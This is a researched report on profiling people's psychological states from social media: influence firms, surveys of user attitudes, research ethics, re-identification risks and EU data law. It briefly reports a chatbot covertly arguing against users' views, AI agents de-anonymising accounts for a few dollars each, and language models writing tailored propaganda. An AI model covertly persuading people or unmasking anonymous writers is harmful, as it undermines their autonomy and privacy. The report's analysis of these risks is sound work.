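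In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. They said GoLaxy's software mines social media to build psychological profiles and writes propaganda messages to fit each person's beliefs and vulnerabilities. The documents showed that the company had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress, and described influence work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy disputed this account.

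If the documents are accurate, GoLaxy, a company working for a government, has nearly every capability that critics of psychological targeting fear. But the documents are the company's description of its own product, and no outside investigator has checked them. Cambridge Analytica's brochures also promised more than its staff believed it could deliver, which a regulator discovered only by using search warrants. Part of GoLaxy's claim is easier to believe than Cambridge Analytica's were, because language models can now write tailored messages cheaply.

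### What recorded cases can establish

In these cases, Facebook altered people's feeds according to the emotions in their friends' posts, a consultancy gave millions of voters personality scores without their knowledge, and researchers profiled Reddit users from their comments in order to argue with them. Later denials and disputes concern how people used the results.

The recorded cases can't show how common such uses are, because of how they came to light. Facebook published its experiment itself, the Zurich researchers told the moderators, and Samaritans issued a press release. The document on teenagers and the files from GoLaxy became public only through leaks. A lender that timed its ads to when people were most distressed would have no reason to disclose it, and the people targeted would see only an ad. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent uses by people who thought they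 had nothing to hide.

The cases offer even weaker evidence on whether profiling changed anyone's mind. Only the Zurich researchers compared profiled messages with ordinary ones, and their result was too imprecise to show whether profiling made messages more persuasive. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a larger controlled test of covert influence. For eight weeks, a chatbot subtly argued against its users' views on an economic policy, and it moved those views by only 0.034 standard deviations. That suggests caution about claims that hidden messages swing elections, though the chatbot waited for the subject to come up and did not time its arguments to the user's mood.

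Meta referred 19,000 people to emergency services in 2025 through its suicide alerts. In at least some of these cases, the emergency services presumably know whether they found someone in danger. An independent review of a random sample would give the first public estimate of how often the alerts are right.

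## What users and patients say in surveys and interviews

Samaritans and the Zurich researchers analysed people's posts without asking them first. In surveys and interviews, people are usually more willing to let software estimate how common depression is than identify individuals who have it. Many also support tools for other people that they would refuse for themselves.

### Group totals and individual flags

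Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016), in *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, held five two-hour focus groups with 26 Twitter users in the western United States. Sixteen said a professional had diagnosed them with depression. The participants' average age was about 27, and the study recruited most of them through a local Reddit page.

Most participants accepted using public tweets to track depression in a population, as long as the results were anonymous and combined into totals. One woman compared this monitoring to fluoride in drinking water, which people can't easily avoid but which she thought did more good than harm. She also said that researchers should have free access to tweets, advertisers should pay and the government should get nothing. Her support for monitoring is hard to reconcile with denying the government access, because the health departments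 that would do much of the monitoring are part of government.

Two participants called the monitoring "creepy". When the researchers asked what that meant, people mostly raised concerns about individuals. They worried that software would take their words out of context, or that others would treat them differently once it had labelled them depressed. One woman with a history of depression thought that if an algorithm told her she seemed low, she might feel worse.

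*The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (Andalibi and Buss, 2020) describes a British national survey by McStay on emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from sources such as posts, faces or voices. Only 8.2% of respondents were comfortable with it if the results were linked to them. Another 30.6% were comfortable if the results were anonymous, bringing the total to about 39%, but 50.6% were uncomfortable either way. Mikal and colleagues' focus groups may have been more positive because the researchers described a public health benefit.

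### Support in principle, refusal in person

Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, asked 183 social media users in Britain about using software to look for signs of depression in Facebook posts so that charities could advertise their services to the people it identified. Of these users, 114 had at some time had depressive symptoms bad enough to make them think about seeking help.

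Among those who answered the final questions, 60% supported the idea, 44% would consent to the analysis of their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable with it without their explicit consent. Respondents were asked to assume that the technique worked well. The validation studies provide little evidence that existing classifiers do, so support for them might be lower.

Other answers in the same survey were less favorable. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people agreed that the analysis could find those who struggle to seek help (3.58), but agreed more strongly that they would worry about their privacy (3.91). On average, they slightly disagreed that the benefit to society outweighed that risk (2.73).

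When researchers have actually asked people for their posts, fewer have agreed. In the Microsoft study, 40% agreed, as did 26% in the emergency department study, where researchers also asked for medical records.

The gap between supporting a tool and wanting it for oneself also appears in research on other kinds of AI. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 American adults about machines with social skills, from chatbots to robots. Participants supported having such machines exist for others far more than they wanted to use them themselves. People who don't want a chatbot can ignore it, but a classifier that searches a platform for people in distress has to process everyone's posts, including those of people who support it only for others.

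In *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions*, Roemmich and Andalibi (2021) interviewed 13 American social media users who had posted about both good and bad experiences in the past year. They asked participants to imagine that a platform had inferred their feelings from one of those posts and then tried to help. Most disliked the idea. A few became more positive when they thought about other people, because it might widen access to support or prevent serious harm. But most also expected it to harm others, for example by giving them bad health information or reminding them of a trauma.

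### Who wants the information, and why

In Ford's survey, people's comfort with the analysis of Facebook posts varied modestly with the organisation behind it. The average was 2.44 out of 5 for advertising by brands, 2.76 for health advice from a body such as the National Health Service (NHS), and 2.79 for mental health charities, all below the neutral score of 3.

Trust varied more in a larger survey. *Exploring the Views of Young People* (Dekel, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,765 people in Britain aged 16 to 24, of whom 82% had self-harmed. About 80% considered mental health charities very or somewhat trustworthy with mental health data for research. The figure was similar for the NHS and 73% for universities. Private companies, local authorities and devolved governments were trusted least.

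The type of data also mattered. While 66% were positive about research use of anonymous health records, 39% were negative about research use of their social media posts, and another 33% would agree to it only under certain conditions. Some considered their posts more personal than their medical records. Several doubted that researchers could anonymise a photograph of someone's face.

People can also distinguish between tracking their activity and reading what they write. In *Exploring User Experiences of the Mom2B mHealth Research App*, a study of an app for research on pregnancy and the period after birth, participants accepted that the app tracked how active they were on social media. One said that recording what she wrote would have been a "deal-breaker".

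People fear manipulation through advertising and political persuasion. *On manipulation by emotional AI* describes ten focus groups with 46 people in Britain, followed by a representative survey of 2,068. Focus group participants worried that profiling on social media would secretly exploit people's weaknesses, and large majorities in the survey were concerned about manipulation. The persuasion experiments found small average gains, but they hardly tested messages sent to people at their weakest moments, so they do not show that this concern is misplaced.

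There is less evidence about policing, and the closest comparison involves phone locations, not posts. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that almost 70% of respondents in one survey supported tracking the phone of someone who seemed likely to commit a crime. Support fell below half in other cases, and more people opposed than supported tracking at protests and polling places. Software that scanned posts for dangerous moods would mostly scan those of people nobody suspected, so it would probably be closer to the unpopular cases.

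Several studies find that health care is the most acceptable purpose, though most people may still not welcome it. The University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI) surveyed nearly 600 Americans about emotion recognition in 11 settings, including social media, job interviews and border control. UMSI's *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports that comfort was highest for health care but low in all 11. The article describes minorities as less comfortable than others but also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people in most settings, so it is unclear which groups object most.

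In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked Americans to judge invented cases in which an employer or a health provider inferred people's emotions for one of 14 purposes. The purpose changed how respondents judged the effect on their privacy, even when the rules on consent and confidentiality were the same.

### People with mental illness and clinicians

Patients were most enthusiastic about a use they would control. One of Mikal's focus groups without depression suggested that a therapist could use software to follow a patient's mood between appointments, with the patient's consent. The researchers asked the three groups with a history of depression about this idea, and most people liked it. One man said he couldn't reliably describe how he had been, and wanted a graph of his moods to show his therapist.

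The same participants disagreed about whether their posts would reveal their mood. One man said his friends could have told from his tweets that he was depressed at school. Another said he withdrew when he felt down, so the software would find only a gap. Ford's survey suggests that such withdrawal is common. Of the 44 people who answered a question about posting in a very low mood, 33 said they posted less than usual. Only 23% of those asked thought a recent low mood would be evident from their public posts.

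Roemmich and Andalibi cite interviews by Costello and Floegel in which people with mental illness distrusted the profit motives behind automated mental health assessments and mood-tracking apps. In Ford's survey, 41% of people who had experienced depression were willing to consent, compared with 53% of others, although chance could explain the difference.

Contact with health services may make people more willing to share their data. Among Dekel's respondents who had harmed themselves, 34% of those who had contacted health services afterwards said they were extremely likely to share mental health data for research, compared with 22% of those who had not. But respondents who had harmed themselves trusted the NHS less than others did. One feared that telling a researcher about self-harm could get them detained in hospital again.

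People with psychosis also tend to prefer monitoring tools they can see. *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, a British survey, found that 60% accepted smartphone apps and 65% accepted wearable devices. Fewer than half accepted passive sensing, in which a device collects data in the background. Most wanted digital tools combined with in-person support. Software that reads social media posts also collects data passively, but the survey didn't cover it.

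People may want human support but not want a stranger to read their posts. Roemmich and Andalibi's participants doubted that software could care about them, and one who had been suicidal thought an automatic helpline number was of little use. But Ford's respondents were less comfortable with a human reading their posts for signs of depression (2.25) than with an algorithm doing so (2.68). Facebook's suicide prevention system relies on human reviewers, so it can't avoid the objection to people reading posts.

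Clinicians would have to act on many of the flags, but the surveys offer little evidence on whether they want them. *Mental Health Staff's Views on Social Media Use Among People with Psychosis* surveyed staff in north-west England and online about related matters, such as how social media affects their patients and whether they contact patients through it. De Choudhury writes that most detection algorithms have been developed without involving the people they affect most, and warns that this can lead to mistrust when the algorithms are used.

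### Why a public post does not settle the matter

Researchers often treat public availability as a reason not to seek consent, as in *Understanding How Discourse Themes in an Online Mental Health Community on Twitter/X*, a study of tweets about bipolar disorder. Some users agree. In all five of Mikal's focus groups, somebody argued that posting on a public site implied consent, and several people said anyone who objected could make their account private or leave.

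The rule that silence means consent assumes people know what they are agreeing to. Some of Mikal's participants thought that deleting old tweets removed them for good, or that nobody could scroll back far enough to find them. Others were careless because they had only a handful of followers. Many did not know that software could search and analyse tweets in bulk. Mikal and colleagues add that people with less internet experience are probably less likely to protect their data, so the rule would apply most often to those who understand it least.

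An inference also contains something the user never published. If Dana, the invented warehouse worker, posts that she sleeps badly, a system might infer that she is probably depressed, which she never told the forum. Greater accuracy would not necessarily make this more acceptable. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of a research project, reports that people found even accurate inferences uncomfortable and saw them as a threat to their control over their own lives.

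Many emotional posts aren't public. In Ford's survey, 75% said they shared their state of mind on Facebook with friends only, and 11% said they did so publicly. A platform can analyse both kinds of post, but it can't justify analysing the friends-only posts by saying they were public.

Young people interviewed for *#BeSeen* (Dekel, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cared about consent even for posts that anyone could see. The 27 participants included 16 refugees and asylum seekers, who were more willing than the others to share data and trusted the government more. Overall, participants were positive about research that benefits the public. In *#TreatmentResistantDepression*, a study of tweets about depression, the researchers took a similar view on privacy. They note that British Psychological Society guidance treats Twitter as public, but they decided that people don't give up their privacy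 by tweeting.

Researchers have a reasonable case for not asking everyone for permission. Asking millions of people is impractical, and a count based only on those who agree could be badly skewed. The risk to each person is also small if the researchers publish only totals. Asking may change the data too. Many of Andalibi and Buss's participants said they would write more vaguely, post less or leave if they knew a platform was inferring their emotions. As a compromise, Owen and colleagues propose that platforms invite users to donate a post to research when they publish it. That would make consent practical, but it would not prevent the skew.

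### Who answered, and when

Focus groups and interviews can show why people object, but not how many do. Even if Roemmich and Andalibi had chosen their 13 participants at random, a view held by one in ten users would be missing from such a group about a quarter of the time. Andalibi and Buss appear to describe the same 13 interviews, so the two papers don't confirm each other. Both report 100 screening responses, 20 invitations and an average interview length of 106 minutes.

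The larger surveys may not have representative samples. Ford and colleagues recruited largely through mental health charities and could not calculate a response rate. People who distrust research are unlikely to fill in a research survey, so the results may understate opposition. Dekel's survey was ten times larger, but 88% of the respondents were female and about 81% were 16 or 17. Only one of Ford's 183 respondents was over 65, so older people are scarce in the research on attitudes as well as in the classifiers' training data.

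Events may also have affected the answers. Ford's survey was open when the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, and several respondents mentioned distrust of Facebook. Mikal's focus groups met in 2015, and Dekel's survey closed in January 2020. All of these participants answered before anyone could profile a stranger by prompting a language model, and they may have been thinking of profiling by a company or a research team.

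Most participants were also judging software they had to imagine. One of Ford's respondents had already seen advertisements for online counselling after posting about a difficult time, and sometimes found them intrusive. People who have been visited by police because of a post could say much more about what a correct or mistaken flag is like, but none of these studies set out to recruit them.

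## Ethics review and safeguards for research data

Many people want researchers to ask permission before analysing their posts, but ethics boards often let researchers proceed without it. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, weighs a study's risks to the people in it before the study begins. Ethics review developed around medical trials, in which participants attend in person and sign a consent form. A study of old Reddit posts has no such participants, and many boards conclude that it has nobody to protect.

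### Why boards exempt public posts

US federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through interaction or identifiable private information. *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) describes two ways for a study to avoid full review. If a review board decides that the study involves no human subjects, the study needs no approval. If it does involve human subjects, the board may still exempt it because the data are already public or because the researcher records them without identifying anyone. An exemption still requires a short application.

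Experts disagree about how ethics rules classify social media research. Benton and colleagues think observing people's posts counts as research on human subjects. One anonymous reviewer of their paper wrote that studies of public posts do not count, while another doubted that public posts would qualify even for an exemption if the data included account names.

*Ethical issues in text mining for mental health* (Skorburg and Friesen, 2020) describes further gaps in US protections. The federal rules bind only institutions that receive federal money, though some states and universities go further. The rules also focus on an "intervention" in somebody's life, but an analysis of posts may affect people only years later, when someone builds a product on it. US health privacy law covers data collected in clinics, so it doesn't protect a suicide risk score that a researcher computes from tweets.

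That last gap shows a weakness in the reasoning behind exemptions, which depends on where the data came from and not on what the researcher makes from them. A file that pairs the account name of Dana, the invented warehouse worker, with a depression score contains a claim about her health that isn't public, even if all the posts used to calculate the score are public.

The ethics board of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul exempted a recent study of a heavily stigmatised condition and waived consent because the posts it used were public. For *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues (2026) collected 75,985 posts from four Reddit communities. Two psychiatrists read 966 posts from a forum about narcissism and marked signs of the disorder, such as grandiosity and lack of empathy. One of their nine labels was for an author who "may exhibit" underlying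 signs, though the post explicitly showed none. The researchers acknowledge that the people who wrote the posts may not expect them to be used for mental health software.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) likewise exempted *Beyond the Flag*, in which a psychiatrist graded 516 posts from a Reddit suicide forum by severity. MIT's committee classified the work as research without human subjects.

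Other institutions are stricter. The University of Warwick's *Ethical approval for research using social media data* requires ethical review for any project that uses social media users' data. But most studies seem to go without ethical review. Relias Media's *For Researchers Using Social Media Data, Consent Is Ethical Worry* reports on an analysis of 367 studies that used Twitter data. Of these, 119 sought a board's approval and none sought consent.

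Ethics boards could reasonably exempt some of this work. Skorburg and Friesen accept that a short project with de-identified data, which the researchers delete afterwards, may not justify asking every person for consent. A board that fully reviewed every word-count study would also have less time for studies that contact people in distress. Teachers College's *methodological ethical implications of social media content analysis* suggests that reviewers use standard checklists to check whether the data are truly public and whether disclosure could harm someone. Checking for harm would probably distinguish a study of film reviews from a study of suicidal posts better than checking whether the data are public.

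### Three areas of tension

In *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States*, Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) sorted the ethical problems of this research into three areas, one of which is the gap in oversight by ethics committees.

Validity is another concern, for both the data and the machine learning. A team can store its data securely, avoid quoting anyone's posts and still release a classifier that mistakes support-seeking for schizophrenia. Ethics boards are poorly placed to notice this. Di Cara and Haworth write in *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction* that research ethics committees are not always well prepared to judge data science.

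The remaining area is the effect on everyone with a stake in the results, including people the software flags and clinicians who have to respond. De Choudhury, who helped write the taxonomy, has since asked whether clinicians would have to learn how the models work, and how a "duty to rescue" would apply when a person and an algorithm share a decision. She also expects software to change the relationship between therapists and patients, and wants people with mental illness to help define what the tools are for.

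Most safeguards in use protect the people whose posts are in a dataset, but few protect the much larger number of people on whom a model trained on that data may later be used.

### What published papers disclose

In *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023) measured how far researchers follow ethicists' advice. They read 129 papers from 2013 to 2022 that predicted mental illness from social media, and checked each for 13 kinds of disclosure.

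| Topic | Share of papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Rules for including or excluding people | 96% |
| Whether the data are public or private | 71% |
| Possible harms | 50% |
| An ethics board | 39% |
| Removal of identities from the data | 33% |
| Consent | 24% |
| How the researchers store the data | 9% |
| Any plan to tell users or moderators about the study's results | 8% |

The 39% figure counts any mention of approval or consent, even a statement that the researchers had not sought it, so the share of papers reporting a board's approval may be lower. Papers most often disclose the details that other teams need to repeat an experiment. In one paper's ethics section, the researchers simply asserted that their public data and methods raised no ethical or moral issues.

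Disclosure is slowly becoming more common. The average paper covered 5.33 of the 13 topics in 2013 and 6.83 in both 2021 and 2022. Ajmani and colleagues project that the average will reach 75% of the topics by 2031. That may be optimistic, because they calculated the growth rate from smoothed figures starting in 2014. At the pace implied by the 2013 and 2022 averages, papers would not reach 75% until about 2040. The share of papers mentioning consent fell from 15% in 2013 to 8% in 2022.

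The count covers only what researchers reported. Some teams probably stored their data on secure servers without saying so, especially when a conference limited paper length. Ajmani and colleagues think researchers are less likely to have obtained consent or reported back to users without mentioning it.

Poor practices also spread through citation. Forty-seven of the papers used datasets that other teams had collected, and many cited the dataset instead of explaining how they stored or shared it. Several papers published between 2015 and 2022 argued that asking users for consent could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues found no further justification for this claim, which conflicts with the usual purpose of consent, to let people refuse.

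### Consent and data donation

Consent prevents researchers from using the posts of people who would object, and it can also improve the data. Di Cara and Haworth work with a long-running study of families in and around Bristol. Participants agreed to let researchers match their tweets to questionnaires they have filled in for years, so the researchers don't have to assume that someone who uses sad words is sad.

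The drawback is a smaller and narrower sample. The Bristol study recruited families in the early 1990s and includes few people from ethnic minorities, so a model trained on its data may work badly for them. In other studies, most people who were asked to share their posts refused.

Data donation, in which volunteers hand over their own accounts, often covers only part of a dataset. Skorburg and Friesen describe a suicide prediction study that combined posts donated through the website OurDataHelps with posts from public Twitter accounts. The study included 418 people who had attempted suicide, only 186 of whom came from the donation site, and 418 comparison users. At least three-quarters of the 836 people had therefore not donated anything.

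Agreeing to a platform's terms is a poor substitute for informed consent. Facebook's terms were about 6,700 words long when it ran its experiment on users' moods. Skorburg and Friesen cite research suggesting that an average reader would need more than half an hour to read them, while people typically spend about half a minute on such documents.

Where consent is impractical, Benton and colleagues suggest that a research group publish a web page that describes its data and lets users opt out by giving their account name. This costs almost nothing, but users would have to know they were in a dataset to think of looking for the page.

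Even full consent protects only the participants. Di Cara and Haworth warn that someone could use their models to infer the mental health of people outside the study, who never agreed to it.

### Names, quotations and re-identification

Removing account names keeps a casual reader of a dataset from seeing who wrote what. Benton and colleagues also recommend removing links and most of the data attached to a post, such as its time and place. They advise storing sensitive labels separately from the posts and connecting the two files with an anonymous code.

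Removing names from posts can weaken research. Aladağ and colleagues kept no record of who had written each post, so they couldn't stop one person's posts from appearing in both the training data and the test data. Their best classifiers averaged an F1 of about 0.90, but some of that may come from recognising an author's style. A random code for each author would have solved this problem, but it would also have linked all of a person's posts, making the person easier to identify.

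Benton and colleagues warn that searching the web for the text of a single message can often reveal who posted it, so they advise researchers to paraphrase sensitive quotations or write artificial examples. For this reason, Aladağ and colleagues paraphrased every example they published.

Paraphrasing makes a paper harder to check, because readers can't see the wording that the classifier responded to. It also protects only the few posts that researchers quote. Other teams need the original text to train a model, so anyone with the dataset can still search for the posts. A paraphrase that keeps the unusual facts may still identify someone. For example, "a warehouse worker on nights, upset about her team's relegation" would considerably narrow the search for the person who wrote the post.

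Linking a person's accounts can do more damage than identifying one post. Benton and colleagues give the example of someone who is open about their identity on Twitter and uses a less identifiable account on a mental health forum. A researcher who connects the two could expose the person's condition to everyone who knows them on Twitter. Even harmless-looking data have allowed such links, as in 2008, when researchers showed that they could identify people in an "anonymous" set of Netflix film ratings using a public film website.

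Language models have made this kind of search cheap. In the test of AI agents described in the first section, each attempt to identify the person behind an anonymous account cost between $1 and $4, so someone could try to identify every author in a dataset of 516 posts for about $2,000 or less. Many of those attempts would probably fail, since a single post from an account created just to write it gives the software little information.

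Datasets that contain whole posting histories are much more exposed to re-identification. The Reddit diagnosis dataset covers more than 9,000 people labelled as depressed, and trying to re-identify all of them would cost between about $9,000 and $37,000. A data broker could afford that, but a curious neighbour could not. Researchers who removed names from older datasets were guarding against manual searches, and they can't recall the copies they have already shared.

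### Sharing data without sharing posts

*Beyond the Flag* releases the IDs of Reddit posts instead of their text, along with a psychiatrist's severity labels and code that rebuilds the dataset from Reddit. The code can't retrieve posts that their authors have deleted, so people can still withdraw something they wrote in a crisis.

The drawback is that the dataset shrinks as users delete their posts. The smallest of the four severity groups has only 54 posts, and the people who wrote them may be more likely than most Reddit users to delete their posts. A team that rebuilds the dataset in 2028 would test its model on a different set of posts, so it couldn't compare its results directly with the original ones.

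A post's identification number leads straight to the post and, usually, to the account that wrote it. Paired with a label such as "Attempt", the number is more revealing than a copy of the text without a name. Deleting the post protects its author only from people who look for it later, since anyone who had already rebuilt the dataset, or who has an old archive of Reddit, would still have the text.

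For this reason the team also gives the data only to named researchers at identifiable institutions who sign a data use agreement. They must promise not to pass the data on, try to identify or contact authors, or use the data for anything except research. Benton and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a database of hospital admissions, whose users must first show a certificate of training in research on human subjects.

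A data use agreement deters careless sharing and gives the data's owner grounds for complaint. But it takes time to administer and shuts out independent researchers. It also depends on people keeping their word, and a breach may be hard to detect. Cambridge Analytica, for example, assured Facebook that it had deleted user data, but later reports cast doubt on this.

Restricting data slows research that might help people. *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows changes in people's mental state across their posts. The team had only about 500 training examples, with one or none for some categories, and blames the scarcity of such data largely on privacy concerns. Benton and colleagues point out that too little research also leads to deaths, since more than 40,000 people die by suicide each year in the United States. They want researchers to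 share data freely if doing so puts nobody at risk, and to attach conditions otherwise.

### Keeping posts off other companies' servers

Researchers who use a commercial language model usually send the posts to the company that runs it, so they depend on that company's security and its promises about what data it keeps. They can avoid this by running a model on their own computers. Hwang and colleagues did so under the rules of a shared research competition, using small models on a single graphics card.

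The *Beyond the Flag* team tested services from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 516 unredacted posts. Its safeguards against other researchers were therefore much tighter than its handling of the same posts during the experiment. Public posts may already be in those companies' training data, which would make the extra exposure smaller, but the team also asked the models to grade each writer's suicide risk.

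The results suggest that the team could have avoided most of this with little loss in performance. The best commercial model had an average F1 of 0.56 across the four severity levels, compared with 0.50 for two freely available models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. On a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, Llama scored 0.68 and the commercial model 0.70. The team ran Llama through an outside service, but a university with suitable hardware could run it in-house.

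Aladağ and colleagues also got their best results from OpenAI's software, but found that several free alternatives came close. They note that the free models have another advantage, because a company can change or withdraw its own model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

Running a model locally does not prevent misuse by the people who run it, and a badly secured university server may be less safe than a large company's. Only 9% of the papers that Ajmani and colleagues read explained how the researchers stored their data, so readers usually can't tell whether it was secure.

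### Clinicians, demographics and disclaimers

Another safeguard is to have clinicians label posts, since they should be less likely than lay readers to mistake a joke, or a worry about a relative, for a symptom. But clinicians are expensive and scarce, and the work can be distressing. The psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag* set their own pace and could stop at any time.

Because clinicians' time is scarce, most posts are labelled by only one person. Two more psychiatrists graded 20 of the 516 suicide forum posts, and the three never differed by more than one severity level. This agreement is encouraging, but the check covered only 4% of the posts. In Aladağ's study, two psychiatrists each labelled a different 483 posts, then checked 15 of the other's.

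A psychiatrist's involvement can also give a label more authority than it deserves. *Beyond the Flag* stresses that its labels record how an expert applied a written scale to one post, without an interview, a medical history or any knowledge of what happened to the writer. A company that accurately advertised a tool as "trained on psychiatrists' ratings" would still mislead most customers.

Reporting who is in a sample lets other people see where a model is likely to fail. Ajmani and colleagues did not include this among the 13 disclosures they counted, and the files released for *Beyond the Flag* contain nothing about the ages, genders or ethnicities of the people who wrote the posts. The *Beyond the Flag* team warns that errors may affect some groups more than others, but nobody can measure this from the files.

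Collecting demographic information also creates risks. Researchers who ask for someone's age, gender and town hold more facts that could identify that person, and researchers who infer these details from posts are profiling people again, sometimes incorrectly. Publishing only totals for the whole sample avoids most of the privacy risk, but researchers still have to compare a model's results across groups to find out whether it works equally well for each.

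The easiest safeguard is to state that a tool doesn't diagnose anyone. *Beyond the Flag* states that the systems it tested are not diagnostic and must not replace clinical judgement. Hwang and colleagues say that trained professionals would need to oversee any use of their system for screening. Such statements may stop an honest reader from misusing a result, but developers who reuse the model don't have to repeat them.

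Warnings about a classifier are better given as numbers, which a hospital manager can act on more easily than a sentence about clinical judgement. For example, Aladağ and colleagues calculated that if 3% of a population had the traits they looked for, only about one in five of their classifier's flags would be correct.

Di Cara co-founded Data Hazards, a project with eleven labels modelled on chemical warning labels. Workshop participants applied four of them to the Bristol research, including "Ranks or Classifies People". Partly in response, she and Haworth predict where someone falls on a scale instead of whether they have an illness. This avoids a false yes-or-no answer, although anyone who obtains the model can easily add a cut-off.

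### Advertisers, employers and governments

An ethics board has no authority over an advertiser, and its advice may not be binding even at a university, as the Zurich experiment on Reddit showed. Macquarie University's *Research using Social Media Data* includes a cautionary case about a political consultancy, evidently Cambridge Analytica, that reused Facebook personality-test data although the project had failed to get ethics approval.

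Boards also review a project before anyone knows what it will lead to. Skorburg and Friesen give the example of Receptiviti, a company whose software analyses employees' emails and workplace messages to tell employers how happy their staff are. The company grew out of James Pennebaker's research on how word use relates to mood. Receptiviti said it meant to report only on groups. Skorburg and Friesen think it would have been unreasonable to expect Pennebaker or his ethics committee to foresee such a product.

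*A computational linguistic study of personal recovery in bipolar disorder* (2019) deliberately omits classification methods in case health insurers use them to assess applicants. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018) raises the same concern about insurers, but reports its prediction results and calls for rules on data protection and ownership.

Withholding a method made more sense in 2019, before an insurer could ask a general language model to guess a person's psychological state from their posts. Di Cara and Haworth suggest building models that need information only the person being assessed can supply, so that they don't work without that person's consent. This would limit the use of those models, but it wouldn't stop someone from prompting a general one.

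Restricted access to good clinical data still limits outsiders in one way, because without posts from people whom clinicians have assessed, a company can't tell how often its guesses are wrong. That might matter to an insurer that has to defend its decisions, but an advertiser selling sleeping pills would lose little by showing the ad to people who sleep well. A platform already has its users' posts and can measure directly which ads they respond to.

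Secrecy also harms the public. If researchers published nothing, people would have to rely on sellers' claims about how accurate these tools are. Di Cara and Haworth argue that much of the field has made big claims from poor data, and that careful studies with consenting participants can show when the methods fail. Such evidence might persuade a school or a border agency not to buy a product. It would have less effect on a buyer who needs only a cheap guess and never has to explain it to the person it describes.

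## Laws and platform rules on inferred mental states

Lawmakers and platforms can stop advertisers that an ethics board can't. Suppose a company collects the public posts of Dana, the invented warehouse worker, and runs them through a classifier that labels her depressed. Because of that label, it shows her an advertisement for a herbal sleep remedy. This is probably illegal in the European Union. In the United States, it depends mostly on which state she lives in.

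### Inferred health data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to sensitive data. The law firm Baker McKenzie quotes the list, which includes data "concerning health" and data "revealing" political opinions. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Dana never published a diagnosis, so her protection depends on whether a guess about her mental state counts as health data.

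The EU's Court of Justice has read the list of sensitive data broadly. A 2022 Lithuanian case concerned officials' declarations of interests, which named their spouses or partners and appeared online. Inside Privacy explains that the Court treated the partner's name as sensitive because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong.

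In a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that customers' order details were health data, even for medicines that need no prescription (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024). A customer might have been buying for someone else, but it was enough that the medicine was for them with "a certain degree of probability". The pharmacist therefore needed explicit consent.

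A depression score is a more direct claim about somebody's health than an order for tablets. The 2023 ruling makes accuracy irrelevant, so the company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that most of the people it flags aren't depressed. It would have a better argument if it had only recorded that Dana tends to click on ads for sleep products and never calculated a depression score. None of these rulings concerned a psychological score computed from posts, so the boundary is uncertain. JD Supra's *Is everything sensitive data* reports lawyers' worry that the 2022 ruling leaves almost nothing outside the protected list.

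The company might also rely on an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. Felzmann and Kennedy (2016) considered this argument in *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health*, under the law that preceded the GDPR. They thought it had some force for someone who regularly posts about hating work, but much less when software relies on the timing of posts or the choice of photo filters, because people don't knowingly reveal anything through these. In 2024 the Court narrowed the exception further. It held that Meta could not use other data about the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's sexual orientation for personalised ads just because he had mentioned his orientation at a public event. By the same reasoning, even a post in which Dana announced a diagnosis would not allow the company to analyse the rest of her history.

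In 2025, a leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would have removed this protection by covering only data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025). A depression score computed from posts about football and bad sleep would have lost its special status, though a post saying "I have depression" would have kept it. The published proposal dropped the change (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

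Other amendments to the GDPR are still pending. National governments agreed on their position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it would allow some use of sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that in late November the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped the European Parliament would settle its position in early 2027. Until the institutions agree on a text, the Court's broad reading stands.

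### Rules on advertising

Under the GDPR, a company can use sensitive data to profile someone who explicitly consents. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is stricter about advertising. It forbids platforms to show people ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data. In draft guidelines from 2025, the European Data Protection Board interprets this ban as applying even with explicit consent, as Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* reports. The ban also covers inferred traits. The law firm Osborne Clarke cites the guidelines' example of a platform that infers someone's religion from the places they visit or the food they buy.

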